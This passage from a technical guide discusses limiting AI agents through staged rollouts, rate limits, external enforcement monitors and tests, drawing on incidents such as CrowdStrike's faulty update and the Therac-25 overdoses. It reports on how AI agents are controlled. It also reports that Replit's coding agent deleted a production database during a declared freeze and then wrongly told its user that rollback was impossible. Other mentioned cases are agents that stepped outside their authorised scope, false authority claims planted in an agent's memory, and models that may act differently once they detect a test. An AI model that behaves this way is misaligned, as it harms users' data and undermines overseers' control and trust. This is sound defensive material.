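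These numbers leave out the time people need to react. If an operator takes 15 minutes to stop the rollout, the fault that was visible after 20 minutes reaches 50 servers instead of ten. Software can react faster by comparing the error rates of updated and unchanged servers and stopping the rollout when the rates differ too much.

The designer can catch slow faults by lengthening only the first wait. If an update gradually fills the servers' memory and crashes them after two hours, a first wait of two and a half hours limits the damage to ten servers. The rollout then takes three and a half hours instead of one and a half.

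A rare fault may not show up in a small first group. If an update crashes one server in 100 at random, the chance that any of the first ten will crash is only about ten per cent. The chance rises to about 40 per cent by the second stage and 92 per cent by the third. Missing this fault does limited harm, because it would crash only about ten of the 1,000 servers. A fault that crashes every server of one type is worse to miss, and it will be missed if the first group contains none of that type. The first group should therefore include every type of server, even if this makes it larger.

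A half-finished rollout can also cause failures. Bilal and colleagues warn that a partly completed network change can send traffic in circles or lose it, even when the final configuration is correct. The limits on the system's state therefore have to hold at every stage of the rollout.

Agents can also start many rollouts at once. An agent that begins 100 updates, each on a different one per cent of the servers, changes every server within minutes, although each rollout is still in its first stage. Allowing only one rollout at a time on each system prevents this and makes it easier to tell which change caused a fault.

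### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the update was available.

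CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required 21 values when Falcon supplied only 20, which made the software read past the end of the list. The program that checked updates before release was also written for 21 values, so it let the update through. Four earlier updates of the same type caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read it. CrowdStrike relied partly on those successes when it released the new update.

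CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data, not code, and did not release in stages. An agent's limits can have the same gap if the agent must deploy new code in stages but may change a setting on every server at once. The limit should depend on what a change can do, regardless of its file type.

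CrowdStrike now releases this content in stages, first to a test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each. It rolls the update back if problems appear, and customers can choose when and where they receive it. If the first stage had reached one per cent of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before starting the next, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would probably have noticed in time, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a common type of notification.

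Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. IT staff had to go to each one in person, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. CrowdStrike responded fairly quickly, in 78 minutes, but nothing had limited how many machines the update could reach in that time.

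### Many agents at once

A cap shared by several agents limits their total actions, but one agent stuck in a loop can use up everyone else's share. The company can prevent this by making each action take one token from the agent's own bucket and one from the group's.

In the account-closing example, each of the ten agents might have a bucket that holds five tokens and refills at ten an hour, while the shared bucket holds 20 and refills at 40 an hour. If an error lasts 45 minutes, one faulty agent can close at most 12 accounts. If all ten are faulty, the shared bucket limits them to 50 closures in total, compared with 120 under the separate buckets alone. Agents on the same model tend to fail together, so the shared bucket has to be small enough for that case.

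An agent that can start other agents may be able to get around its limit if the software gives each new agent a full bucket, so new agents should draw on the bucket of the agent that started them. An agent with several credentials may also be able to get around its limit if the software counts actions by credential. Some actions also need a limit per target. Ten agents in different departments might each send the same customer one reminder a day, and the customer would receive ten a day even though no agent was over its limit.

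A company can set a shared limit for its own agents but not for its competitors' agents. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, warn that trading firms may unknowingly train similar agents on the same public data, causing them to buy and sell together. In their simulation of two trading agents, the risk that both suffer large losses together rises from 39.2 to 79.3 per cent. The data are synthetic, so these figures illustrate how to calculate the risk but don't estimate it for real markets.

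Aldridge and Krawciw cite a precedent from August 2007 that did not involve AI agents. One or more large investment funds had to sell holdings quickly, which moved prices and caused losses at other funds that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection with them. Aldridge and Krawciw also cite simulations in which trading agents learned to keep their profits high at other traders' expense, without any agreement or instruction to cooperate. Each firm can cap its own trades, but it doesn't know how much the others are about to sell, so limiting the total falls to exchanges and regulators. Exchanges already do this crudely by halting trading after a sharp fall in prices.

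### Agents in network and IT operations

Researchers have tested agents much more often for diagnosing faults than for fixing them. Bilal and colleagues examined 185 works, with a search that ran to 28 August 2026. Only 28 directly tested language models on network or IT operations, and 13 of those described a system doing operational work:

| What the system may do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Find and summarise information | 1 |
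| Diagnose faults with tools that only read data | 7 |
| Propose changes or make a limited set of them | 5 |
| Control operations broadly without a person | 0 |

Four of the last five systems carried out changes, mostly in controlled settings. In one study, an agent built on GPT-4 worked through 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox. In another, a language model wrote and ran repair scripts for faults in an application made up of many small services. The survey treats the sandboxes and restricted tools as part of these results, so the agents might perform worse or do more damage with freer access to live systems.

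None of the 13 studies tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it. None independently assessed whether the rollback worked. This gap matters because staged rollout depends on being able to stop a change and reverse it.

The survey may miss some company practices because companies describe some of their systems only in internal or product documents. But the published evidence does not justify giving an agent broad control of a live network.

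Bilal and colleagues recommend that agents acting alone have a narrow action envelope, a cap on how often they act, continuous monitoring and automatic rollback. Company policy should divide the permitted actions into low and high risk, and software outside the model should enforce the division. Switching users from a failed web server to a spare is usually low risk if the servers store no data of their own. Changing which copy of a database accepts new entries is riskier because it can lose entries or put them in the wrong order.

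They also propose a risk score for each change:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage).

Reach is how far the damage could extend, novelty is how much the change differs from ones known to be safe, and test coverage is how thoroughly existing tests exercise the parts the change affects. The company chooses the weights α, β and γ and lets the agent act only if the score is below a threshold. Because the score is a weighted sum, a familiar and well-tested change can score low even if it affects every server. The faulty CrowdStrike update looked familiar and had passed its checks. A separate cap on reach, such as the limit on the number of affected users, keeps such changes from affecting every server.

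The whole scheme is a proposal. Better evidence for limits on speed and reach comes from outages of ordinary software such as S3 and Falcon, after which operators added such limits. In their accounts of the outages, the operators explain why the new limits should help but don't measure how many later failures the limits prevented.

### When limits slow down a repair

Rate limits do the most harm during an outage. If all 1,000 servers are down and the agent has a working fix, the four-stage schedule keeps the average server down for 81 minutes longer than fixing them all at once. Five-minute waits reduce that extra delay to about 13 minutes. A company can approve this faster schedule in advance, since a bad change does less harm to servers that are already down, and staff can often tell within minutes whether a fix works. It should still keep the first stage, because a bad fix could destroy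 data that the outage left intact.

When only some servers are down, the agent should repair those and leave the working ones alone. Knight Capital's technicians spread their fault by changing the seven servers that were still working. Going back to an earlier version that ran well is usually safer than trying a new fix, so the limit on going back can be looser, much as the tank agent may lower the temperature faster than it may raise it. But the earlier version may not be able to read data written by the new one, and the company should test this before it relies on going back quickly.

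An agent may also use up its allowance on routine work just before an outage. The company can reserve part of the allowance for repairs and let only a person release it.

Many organisations will also want an emergency exemption, but staff may get used to the faster route and use it for ordinary work. CrowdStrike's experience suggests how this can happen. The company used Rapid Response Content to respond quickly to new threats, but the update of 19 July was a routine one that collected data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it by an hour for a first stage would probably have done customers little harm. Delay does more harm when an update blocks an attack already in progress, so the wait should depend on how urgent the update is rather than on which route it usually takes.

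An exemption is safer if it raises specific limits to values chosen in advance and expires after, say, an hour. A person, not the agent, should grant it. Some limits should stay in force during the exemption, such as the minimum number of servers and the ban on deleting backups.

Bilal and colleagues recommend logging emergency bypasses separately from ordinary approvals, which makes them easy to count. If one change in five goes through the emergency route, either the normal limits are too tight or staff are avoiding them. Reading the entries should show which, because a real emergency will coincide with a recorded outage.

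## Enforcing the limits outside the agent

Even a carefully calculated limit doesn't contain an agent's errors if the agent can ignore it. An enforcement layer between the agent and the system has to check the agent's actions against the limits. For physical equipment, this layer must also be able to take over control.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is only a request

A language model receives its instructions as text, along with the user's messages, documents and tool output. The instructions make some actions more likely, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

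In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025).

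The freeze existed only in the conversation. SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both development and live data. The agent could write to that database. SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a real freeze on Replit's platform at the time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking the live app. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy, so it has no direct way to delete those records, whatever happens in the conversation.

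The agent can still change the production database indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. SaaStr also points out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to withdraw the agent's write permission until a person restored it.

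Enforcing limits outside the agent is just as important for reading data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, three AWS specialists, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If an agent answers questions about company records, a prompt can tell it to show each user only what that user may see, but someone may persuade it to show more. The guidance states that "the model is never the control" and recommends applying the user's own permissions to the database query, so that forbidden records never reach the model.

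*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested both approaches on agents that manage files. The prompt-based defences worked on some models but not others, and attackers could bypass them. An external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and under it the agent removed no files outside its authorised scope in 1,350 sandbox trials. The paper describes these results as a check that the software works as designed, since fixed rules give the same answer every time. It doesn't estimate how well the monitor would withstand new kinds of attack.

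Prompts are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the rules will run into the limits less often.

### What an enforcement layer needs

Computer security has a standard for such a layer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The report assumes that some users are malicious and can run any program they like. It recommends a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

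- Nobody it controls can tamper with it.
- Every action passes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement means that an AI agent's account cannot edit the monitor's rules, restart it or change its log. The second means that the agent has no route around the monitor, such as a database login alongside its narrow tools. Anderson adds that any programs the monitor lets through unchecked become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. For example, if a company exempts its nightly backup script from the checks and the agent can edit that script, the agent can do anything the script can do.

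Anderson's example of a failure is a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the computer suspended this check whenever the operating system did something for the program, such as reading a file. The operating system therefore counted as part of the monitor, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

A second language model that reviews the first one's actions is not a reference monitor, because nobody can analyse it completely. It may still catch mistakes that fixed rules miss.

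*Agenra* (2026) addresses the size requirement with a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that their code meets a specification. The proofs don't show that the company chose the right rules. The monitor cannot enforce a rule the company forgot, and if an attacker changes an address in the company directory, the monitor will follow its rules and approve a message to the wrong person.

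Monitors also differ in what they check. CaMeL, described earlier, tracks where data came from. *ConfGuard* (2026), built for agents that help maintain machines, compares values with a calibrated physical model of the machine, so it could reject a physically impossible figure even if it came from a trusted source. A company can run both kinds of check, since each catches calls that the other lets through.

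### Switching to a simple controller

Refusing a command is often not enough to keep a physical process safe, because the process continues regardless. A vehicle heading for a wall needs something to apply the brakes. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, adds a second controller for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify, proposes a command.
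2. A decision module works out whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the system safe after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.
4. Once the system has recovered, the complex controller may get control back.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe "recoverable". They form that controller's safe set, so weaker brakes or a slower cooling system shrink the set.

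Suppose the contents of the heated tank must not exceed 70 °C. The complex controller is the agent, and the trusted one is a circuit that turns the heater off and the cooling on. Heat already in the tank's walls keeps warming the contents for a while. If the temperature T is rising by r degrees a minute when the circuit takes over, it will rise by another 5r before it starts to fall. The tank is recoverable only if

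T + 5r ≤ 70.

The decision module checks once a minute, so it also has to allow for any change before the next check. If the contents can warm by at most 1 °C in that minute and r can increase by at most 0.2, then T + 5r can increase by at most 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The module must therefore switch as soon as T + 5r exceeds 68.

| Warming per minute | Temperature above which the circuit takes over |
|---|---|
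| None | 68 °C |
| 0.4 °C | 66 °C |
| 1 °C | 63 °C |

If the contents were warming by 1 °C a minute and the module waited until the thermometer showed 70 °C, the contents would reach 75 °C. A decision module with only a thermometer and a fixed threshold would have to switch at 63 °C every time, so the agent could not hold the tank at 65 °C.

The rule for returning control to the agent matters too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes "unlatched" designs, which return control as soon as the system is back in the safe set, and "latched" ones, which wait for a stated release condition. An unlatched circuit on the tank might return control after a minute of cooling, and the agent might then start heating again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the trusted controller to stay in charge for a minimum time so that the system settles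 first. A minimum time doesn't stop an agent from repeating the same error, so after a second takeover in one shift, for example, the tank should stay under the circuit's control until a person has looked at it.

Simplex protects against any fault in the complex controller, but it assumes that everything else works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the trusted controller must run correctly in every control cycle. If all three programs run on the same computer, an operating system crash disables the protection as well as the agent.

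The designer also has to know which states are recoverable. If the estimate is too generous, the system switches to the trusted controller too late, and if it is too cautious, the trusted controller keeps interrupting unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes alternatives that do part of this work while the system runs. One verifies each proposed sequence of commands and falls back on a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

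The same arrangement can work for software. When an agent updates servers, the trusted controller could be a short script that halts the rollout and restores the previous version. The system is recoverable as long as the previous version can still read the data.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for any mechanism that checks a controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. The controller may also be a human pilot. Simplex and the barrier-function filter are both forms of runtime assurance.

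*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* opens with the case of a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then levelled the wings and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

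A system that took over at 15,000 feet would have left more room, but it would also interrupt pilots who were diving on purpose. The trusted manoeuvre also has to suit the vehicle. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup may be to circle in a clear area.

The method appeals to designers of AI systems because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works. If the model of the aircraft is accurate and the monitor and backup work correctly, the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the controller commands, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they replace the controller. This would save a lot of work for companies that change their agent's language model every few months. But the guarantee covers only the limits that someone wrote down, and Anthropic's incident agent surprised its reviewers without exceeding its permissions.

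ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, sets out how to use the method when seeking approval for an aircraft. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a later revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. A rigorously developed monitor watches a function too complex to certify in the usual way, and switches to a similarly well-developed recovery function when the aircraft nears a preset limit. Following the standard doesn't prove that an aircraft is safe, because the applicant still has to show that the limits are right, that the monitor's inputs are trustworthy, and that the recovery function works from every state in which the switch might occur.

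### Shields for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it will try dangerous actions during training. Researchers call an enforcement layer for such an agent a shield.

To build a shield, a designer writes the safety rule in formal logic and makes a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. Software then works out which actions in each state leave the agent able to follow the rule from then on. The shield either offers the agent only those actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

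A warehouse robot might have to keep its battery from running flat. At 30 per cent charge it may go anywhere. If the next job would leave it with 10 per cent and it would need 12 to get back to the charger, the shield removes that job from its options, even though the battery would not yet be flat when the job ended.

The guarantee covers even the random actions at the start of training, but only if the simplified model includes everything that can happen. If a blocked aisle doubles the distance to the charger and the model doesn't allow for it, the robot can still run out of battery. The calculation also becomes impractical as the number of states grows, which rules out a complete shield for an agent that can run any program on a computer.

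An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. Reducing the agent's reward for each correction encourages it to choose safe actions itself. Even so, nobody should remove the shield after training just because the agent seems to behave well.

### An agent that writes recipes for X-ray mirrors

A study from September 2026 shows what an enforcement layer looks like in a working laboratory. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an agent make mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote a recipe, a program that tells a vacuum coating machine which material to deposit and for how long. It reached the machine through 17 tools, divided into three tiers:

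| Tier | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Show the state of the machine, its rules and its logs |
| Recipe | 4 | Check, upload, start or abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Command a device directly |

The agent's key covered the first two tiers. The application that controls the machine ran all the checks, comparing every command with the key's tier. The software connecting the agent to the application only passed calls along. An installation-wide setting could lower the tier of every key at once.

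The agent's commands went through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' control panels, so an interlock that stopped a person from opening a valve also stopped the agent. This is better than a separate set of rules for the agent, because nobody has to keep two sets consistent.

The application enforced only some of the limits. The operator enforced those on coating thickness, run length and how fast the power could rise, and a person had to authorise any new pair of materials. These rules were written down, but the agent could have broken them if the operator had not noticed.

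The layer pairs in the first two mirrors were about 20 per cent too thick, although the recipe had passed every check. The agent corrected the recipe from measurements, and the error fell to 2.26 per cent and then to 0.79. In another run, the machine ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because an operator had forgotten the glass and no sensor could detect that it was missing. Before the mirror runs, Penkov also found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration. The safety layer could not detect this, so a rule about one gas would have applied to the other.

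The study is most useful for its list of hazards in the connection between agent and machine:

- A command returned "accepted" before the machine had done anything. An interlock could still block it afterwards, and the refusal appeared only in the event log.
- After a lost connection, nobody could tell from the reply whether a command had run. The software repeated only read commands, because sending "toggle the valve" twice would undo the first.
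- The application accepted one form of power-supply command and silently discarded it, so the caller believed the supply was on when it was off.
- An abort command returned immediately, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds. A dialog box waiting for an operator could stall it for longer.
- When a recipe paused at a fault, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a state for the machine to hold in.

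The agent can remedy most of these problems by reading the device's state after every command. The designer has to fix the last one by deciding what a paused machine should do.

Nobody deliberately tried to defeat this safety layer, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. The study reports 16 defects, many of them in that software, which makes it more credible than a sales document. It also describes a stricter test at another laboratory, where a filter checked code written by language models for a quantum computing experiment. Researchers there ran 1,932 attack scripts and found that attackers could evade one stage of the filter, though it approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set.

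### Therac-25

The mirror machine's interlocks were part of its control application, so a single fault could disable them while the application was sending wrong commands. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, shows how dangerous this can be. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died as a result.

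The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly.

Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. One fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up wrongly. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but on that machine it blew fuses and harmed nobody.

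The way the machine reported errors made things worse. In one accident the screen showed a low dose reading and "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator, used to frequent minor faults, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

The Therac-20 ran for years without anyone discovering that its interlocks were preventing harm from a software fault. A company could make the same mistake by removing a limit because the agent has never caused harm. A log of how often the limit blocked a command would show whether the agent's good record depended on the limit.

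After the accidents, the manufacturer added hardware that could shut off the beam without relying on the software. The equivalent for the heated tank is a thermal switch with its own sensor that cuts the heater's power at a fixed temperature and has no connection to the agent or the enforcement layer.

### What to do when a command breaks a limit

The enforcement layer can refuse the command, reduce it to the permitted value, ask a person, or put the system into its safe state, and the right choice depends on the action.

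| Response | Works well for | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Payments, deletions and messages | Leaving things as they are is dangerous |
| Reduce | Speeds, flows and temperatures slightly over a limit | The value suggests a mistake, or doing part of the action is worse than doing nothing |
| Ask a person | Rare, serious actions that can wait | Nobody can answer in time, or people approve by habit |
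| Go to the safe state | Repeated violations, or lost sensors | Stopping does more harm than the violation, or the system can't stop quickly |

When the software refuses a command, the previous command stays in force. Suppose the tank is overheating with a setpoint of 70 °C, and the agent asks for 45 °C, which is below the permitted minimum of 50 °C. If the software refuses, the setpoint stays at 70 °C. It is much better for the software to lower the setpoint to 50 °C.

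For money, refusing an excessive request is better than reducing it to the maximum. Suppose an agent trying to refund $4.50 on a $45 order enters 450, confusing cents with dollars. If the software reduces the amount to the maximum, the customer receives $45, ten times the intended refund. A refusal would have exposed the error. Even for temperatures, requests for 71 °C and 600 °C should be handled differently, because the second is probably a fault that someone should investigate.

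A monitor can also decide too early whether to allow an action. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor often cannot tell whether an action is authorised, because it can only roughly trace where the agent's information came from and nobody can fully specify the user's intent beforehand. It then has to block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* instead holds the effects of the agent's actions until it can check them. The agent can edit files in a staging area, and the real files change only after approval. Messages to outsiders are held because nobody can recall them, and if the agent needs a reply before it can continue, it has to wait too. Checking at the end adds little overhead if most of the agent's work is legitimate, but holding doesn't help with a process that needs a command every second.

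Several responses can work in sequence. In the Korean dry room, five refusals in a row ended the run. The guidance by Rittenhouse and Johnson recommends a similar "circuit breaker" that suspends an agent at a set threshold without waiting for a person. They reason that a person might reconsider after a warning but an agent will not. To contain the agent, the company then simultaneously revokes its credentials and sessions, blocks outgoing traffic, disables its tools and freezes their state, and restricts access to data while recording more.

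Suspending an agent can leave a job half done. If it was moving customer records from one database to another, some may be in both and some in neither. The designer should decide in advance who or what finishes or reverses the job. On physical equipment, the trusted controller has to take over the moment the agent loses access.

### What the agent should be told

A monitor has to report its refusals to the agent, just as a filter has to report the commands it changes. *Kairos* requires such a report whenever the monitor refuses an action it had been holding. The mirror study shows that "accepted" and "done" need to be separate statuses, and that a lost connection needs a third, "unknown", so that the agent checks the device before trying again.

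A useful reply also gives the reason, the value now in force and the earliest time the agent can try again. For the tank, it might read: "Refused. The largest step is 1 °C. The setpoint is still 60 °C. The next change is possible at 14:30." The agent can then choose a smaller step without guessing, unlike the dry-room agents.

Revealing less can be better when the limit protects a secret. The electronic notebook in the mirror laboratory gave the agent the same answer for a record outside its project as for one that didn't exist, so the agent couldn't use refusals to learn what the notebook contained. Explaining a limit can also make it easier to get around, for example by splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

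The reply to a refused request should indicate when retrying is pointless. In the mirror study, the application refused three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode. The agent's instructions were to stop, but it harmlessly kept checking whether the mode had changed.

Text the agent reads must never be able to change its limits. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* observes that a model cannot verify a claim of authority from the text that contains it. If a document in the agent's memory falsely says that an administrator has lifted the cap, the agent may believe it and request a $900 refund, but the payment software will still refuse the request.

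### Harm that the layer lets through

An agent can do harm while obeying every rule the enforcement layer applies. The monitor that prevented every deletion outside the authorised scope allowed deletions inside it in 31 of 42 trials that tested misuse of the agent's legitimate authority. Every request came through an approved channel and named a permitted file, but the user did not want the file deleted. A narrower scope would reduce the loss, and a delay before deletion would make it recoverable.

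The boundary may also have gaps. In 2026 developers reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. A designer should therefore plan for the boundary to fail, and keep some protection that doesn't depend on it. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

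## Testing the limits and deciding when to widen them

A limit that has never blocked a command may be working, or it may not be connected to anything, like the $2 million limit at Knight Capital. A company can test the limit to find out, and can use the results as evidence when someone asks to give the agent more freedom.

### Five tests

A company can start with tests that cannot harm the system and move on to more realistic ones.

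| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past operations | Which legitimate actions the limits would refuse | How the agent will behave |
| Inject wrong commands and false readings | Whether the enforcement layer stops known kinds of error | Whether it stops kinds that nobody thought to inject |
| Simulate | How the agent and the limits work together, even in dangerous situations | Anything the simulator leaves out |
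| Log the agent's actions without carrying them out | What the agent would do with real inputs | What its actions would lead to |
| Run live with narrow limits | Effects on the real system | Rare errors, or behaviour under wider limits |

Replay needs only old logs and the enforcement layer. Suppose operators changed the heated tank's setpoint 500 times last year, and a step limit of 1 °C would have blocked 60 of those changes. If 55 of the 60 were increases of 1.5 °C at the start of a batch, the designer might loosen the limit for that phase only. The log has to cover bad days as well as ordinary ones, and a short log can easily miss them: an event that happens about once a year has only an eight per cent chance of appearing in a 30-day log. The designer should also replay known accidents, including those at other companies, to see whether the limits would have stopped them.

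A tester injects errors by sending wrong commands straight to the enforcement layer, because a capable model may rarely produce them. If the tank's setpoint may range from 50 to 70 °C, the tester might send 70, 70.1, 600, a blank, and "not a number", a special value that programs produce when a calculation fails. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with "not a number" is false, so a check that rejects values below 50 or above 70 lets it through, while a check that accepts only values from 50 to 70 rejects it. The tester should also send the same command twice, many small commands in a row, and commands from two agents at once.

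Tests with false sensor readings need the same variety. The flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 accident was triggered only by two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a test with one long-lasting fault would not have exposed it.

Before relying on a simulator, the designer can run it with last year's setpoints and check that it reproduces last year's temperatures. Even with a good simulator, the test results may be misleading if the language model behaves differently when it detects a test.

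Logging actions without carrying them out works well for the refund agent, because each request is independent of the others and the staff's own decisions provide a comparison. It works less well for the tank. If the agent raises the setpoint to 61 °C and nobody carries out the change, its next command responds to a failure that the test caused. The tester should compare only the agent's first command with what the operator did, then restart the agent.

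In the live run, the limits should be narrow enough that the company can tolerate the worst error possible within them. The company should keep injecting some test requests afterwards, such as a monthly request for 71 °C to check that the layer still rejects it.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- Harmful actions passed are the share of harmful test actions that the enforcement layer lets through.
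- Legitimate actions refused are the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or holds for a person.
- Tasks completed are the share of tasks that the agent finishes within the limits. The designer should compare this with the same tasks in simulation without limits, since unrestricted agents fail too.
- The largest change reached is the furthest the system itself moves, including any movement after the agent stops.
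- Response time is the one that the company measures in practice, which may be longer than the one it assumed.

There is a trade-off between the first two measures. Suppose the online shop replays 1,000 past refund requests, 40 of which staff later found to be invalid, to see what three different caps would do if the agent approved every request.

| Cap for paying alone | Invalid refunds paid | Valid refunds held for a supervisor |
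|---|---|---|
| $20 | 16 of 40 | 376 of 960 |
| $50 | 28 of 40 | 88 of 960 |
| $100 | 33 of 40 | 33 of 960 |

With the $50 cap, 70 per cent of the invalid refunds get through, but a seller could truthfully describe them as 2.8 per cent of all requests. The cap still limits each of those losses to $50, as intended.

If the largest change in a test exceeds the calculated ceiling, the calculation has left something out, such as heat stored in the tank's walls.

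To measure response time, a tester injects a harmless error at a quiet hour, without warning the people on duty. Suppose the company assumed 45 minutes for the account-closing agent, but the slowest of five drills took 70. If the agent can close 20 accounts in a burst and then 40 an hour, an error could close about 67 accounts instead of 50. To stay within 50, the company would have to cut the rate to 25 an hour. Even 70 minutes is optimistic, because if conditions stay the same, there is a one-in-six chance that the next response takes longer than all five drills.

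### Reading refusals

A refused command may mean that the agent chose badly, that the limit is too tight or that the agent lacked information. To find out which, someone who knows the job can review a sample of refused commands and ask whether a competent operator with all the facts would have sent them. If so, the limit is too tight. If not, the reviewer checks whether the agent had those facts.

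| Command refused on the tank | What the reviewer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the setpoint from 60 to 62 °C | Operators safely make this change in one step | A larger step limit for this recipe |
| Set 75 °C | The agent had a recipe that called for 65 °C | A better model or clearer instructions |
| Raise the setpoint again after ten minutes | Nobody had told the agent about the waiting time | Include the waiting time in the reply |

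Refusal counts can mislead. If the tank agent logs 40 refusals in a week and 31 of them are the same request repeated on one night, the reviewer has ten problems to look into. Refusals may also just show that an agent is discovering its limits, as in the Korean dry room.

Raising a limit every time the agent reaches it would defeat its purpose. A sudden drop to zero refusals also needs investigating, because the log may have failed or the agent may have found another route to the system.

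### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p on each action, independently of its other actions. The chance that n actions in a row contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to five per cent, because an agent with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. The bound is therefore

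p ≤ 3/n.

After 300 actions without an error, an agent's error rate could still be as high as one per cent, which would mean ten errors a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

| Clean actions | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |
| 1,100,000 | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

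The agent needs three years to build the record in the last row. To show that an error happens less than once in a given period, a company needs about three such periods without an error. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the record doesn't show that. A single error in n actions raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6 per cent for 300 actions.

The calculation covers only errors that somebody would have noticed. If the company's checks catch half of all errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. If wrong billing addresses take a month to come to light, the last month's changes don't count yet. The actions also have to be independent. If an agent closes 3,000 accounts from one list under one instruction, that is closer to one test than to 3,000.

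A limit can make up for a short record. After 300 clean refunds of at most $50 each, the expected loss is at most 50 cents a refund, or $180 a day for the shop's 360 requests under the cap. The shop can decide whether it can afford that loss without knowing the true error rate.

### When the record stops counting

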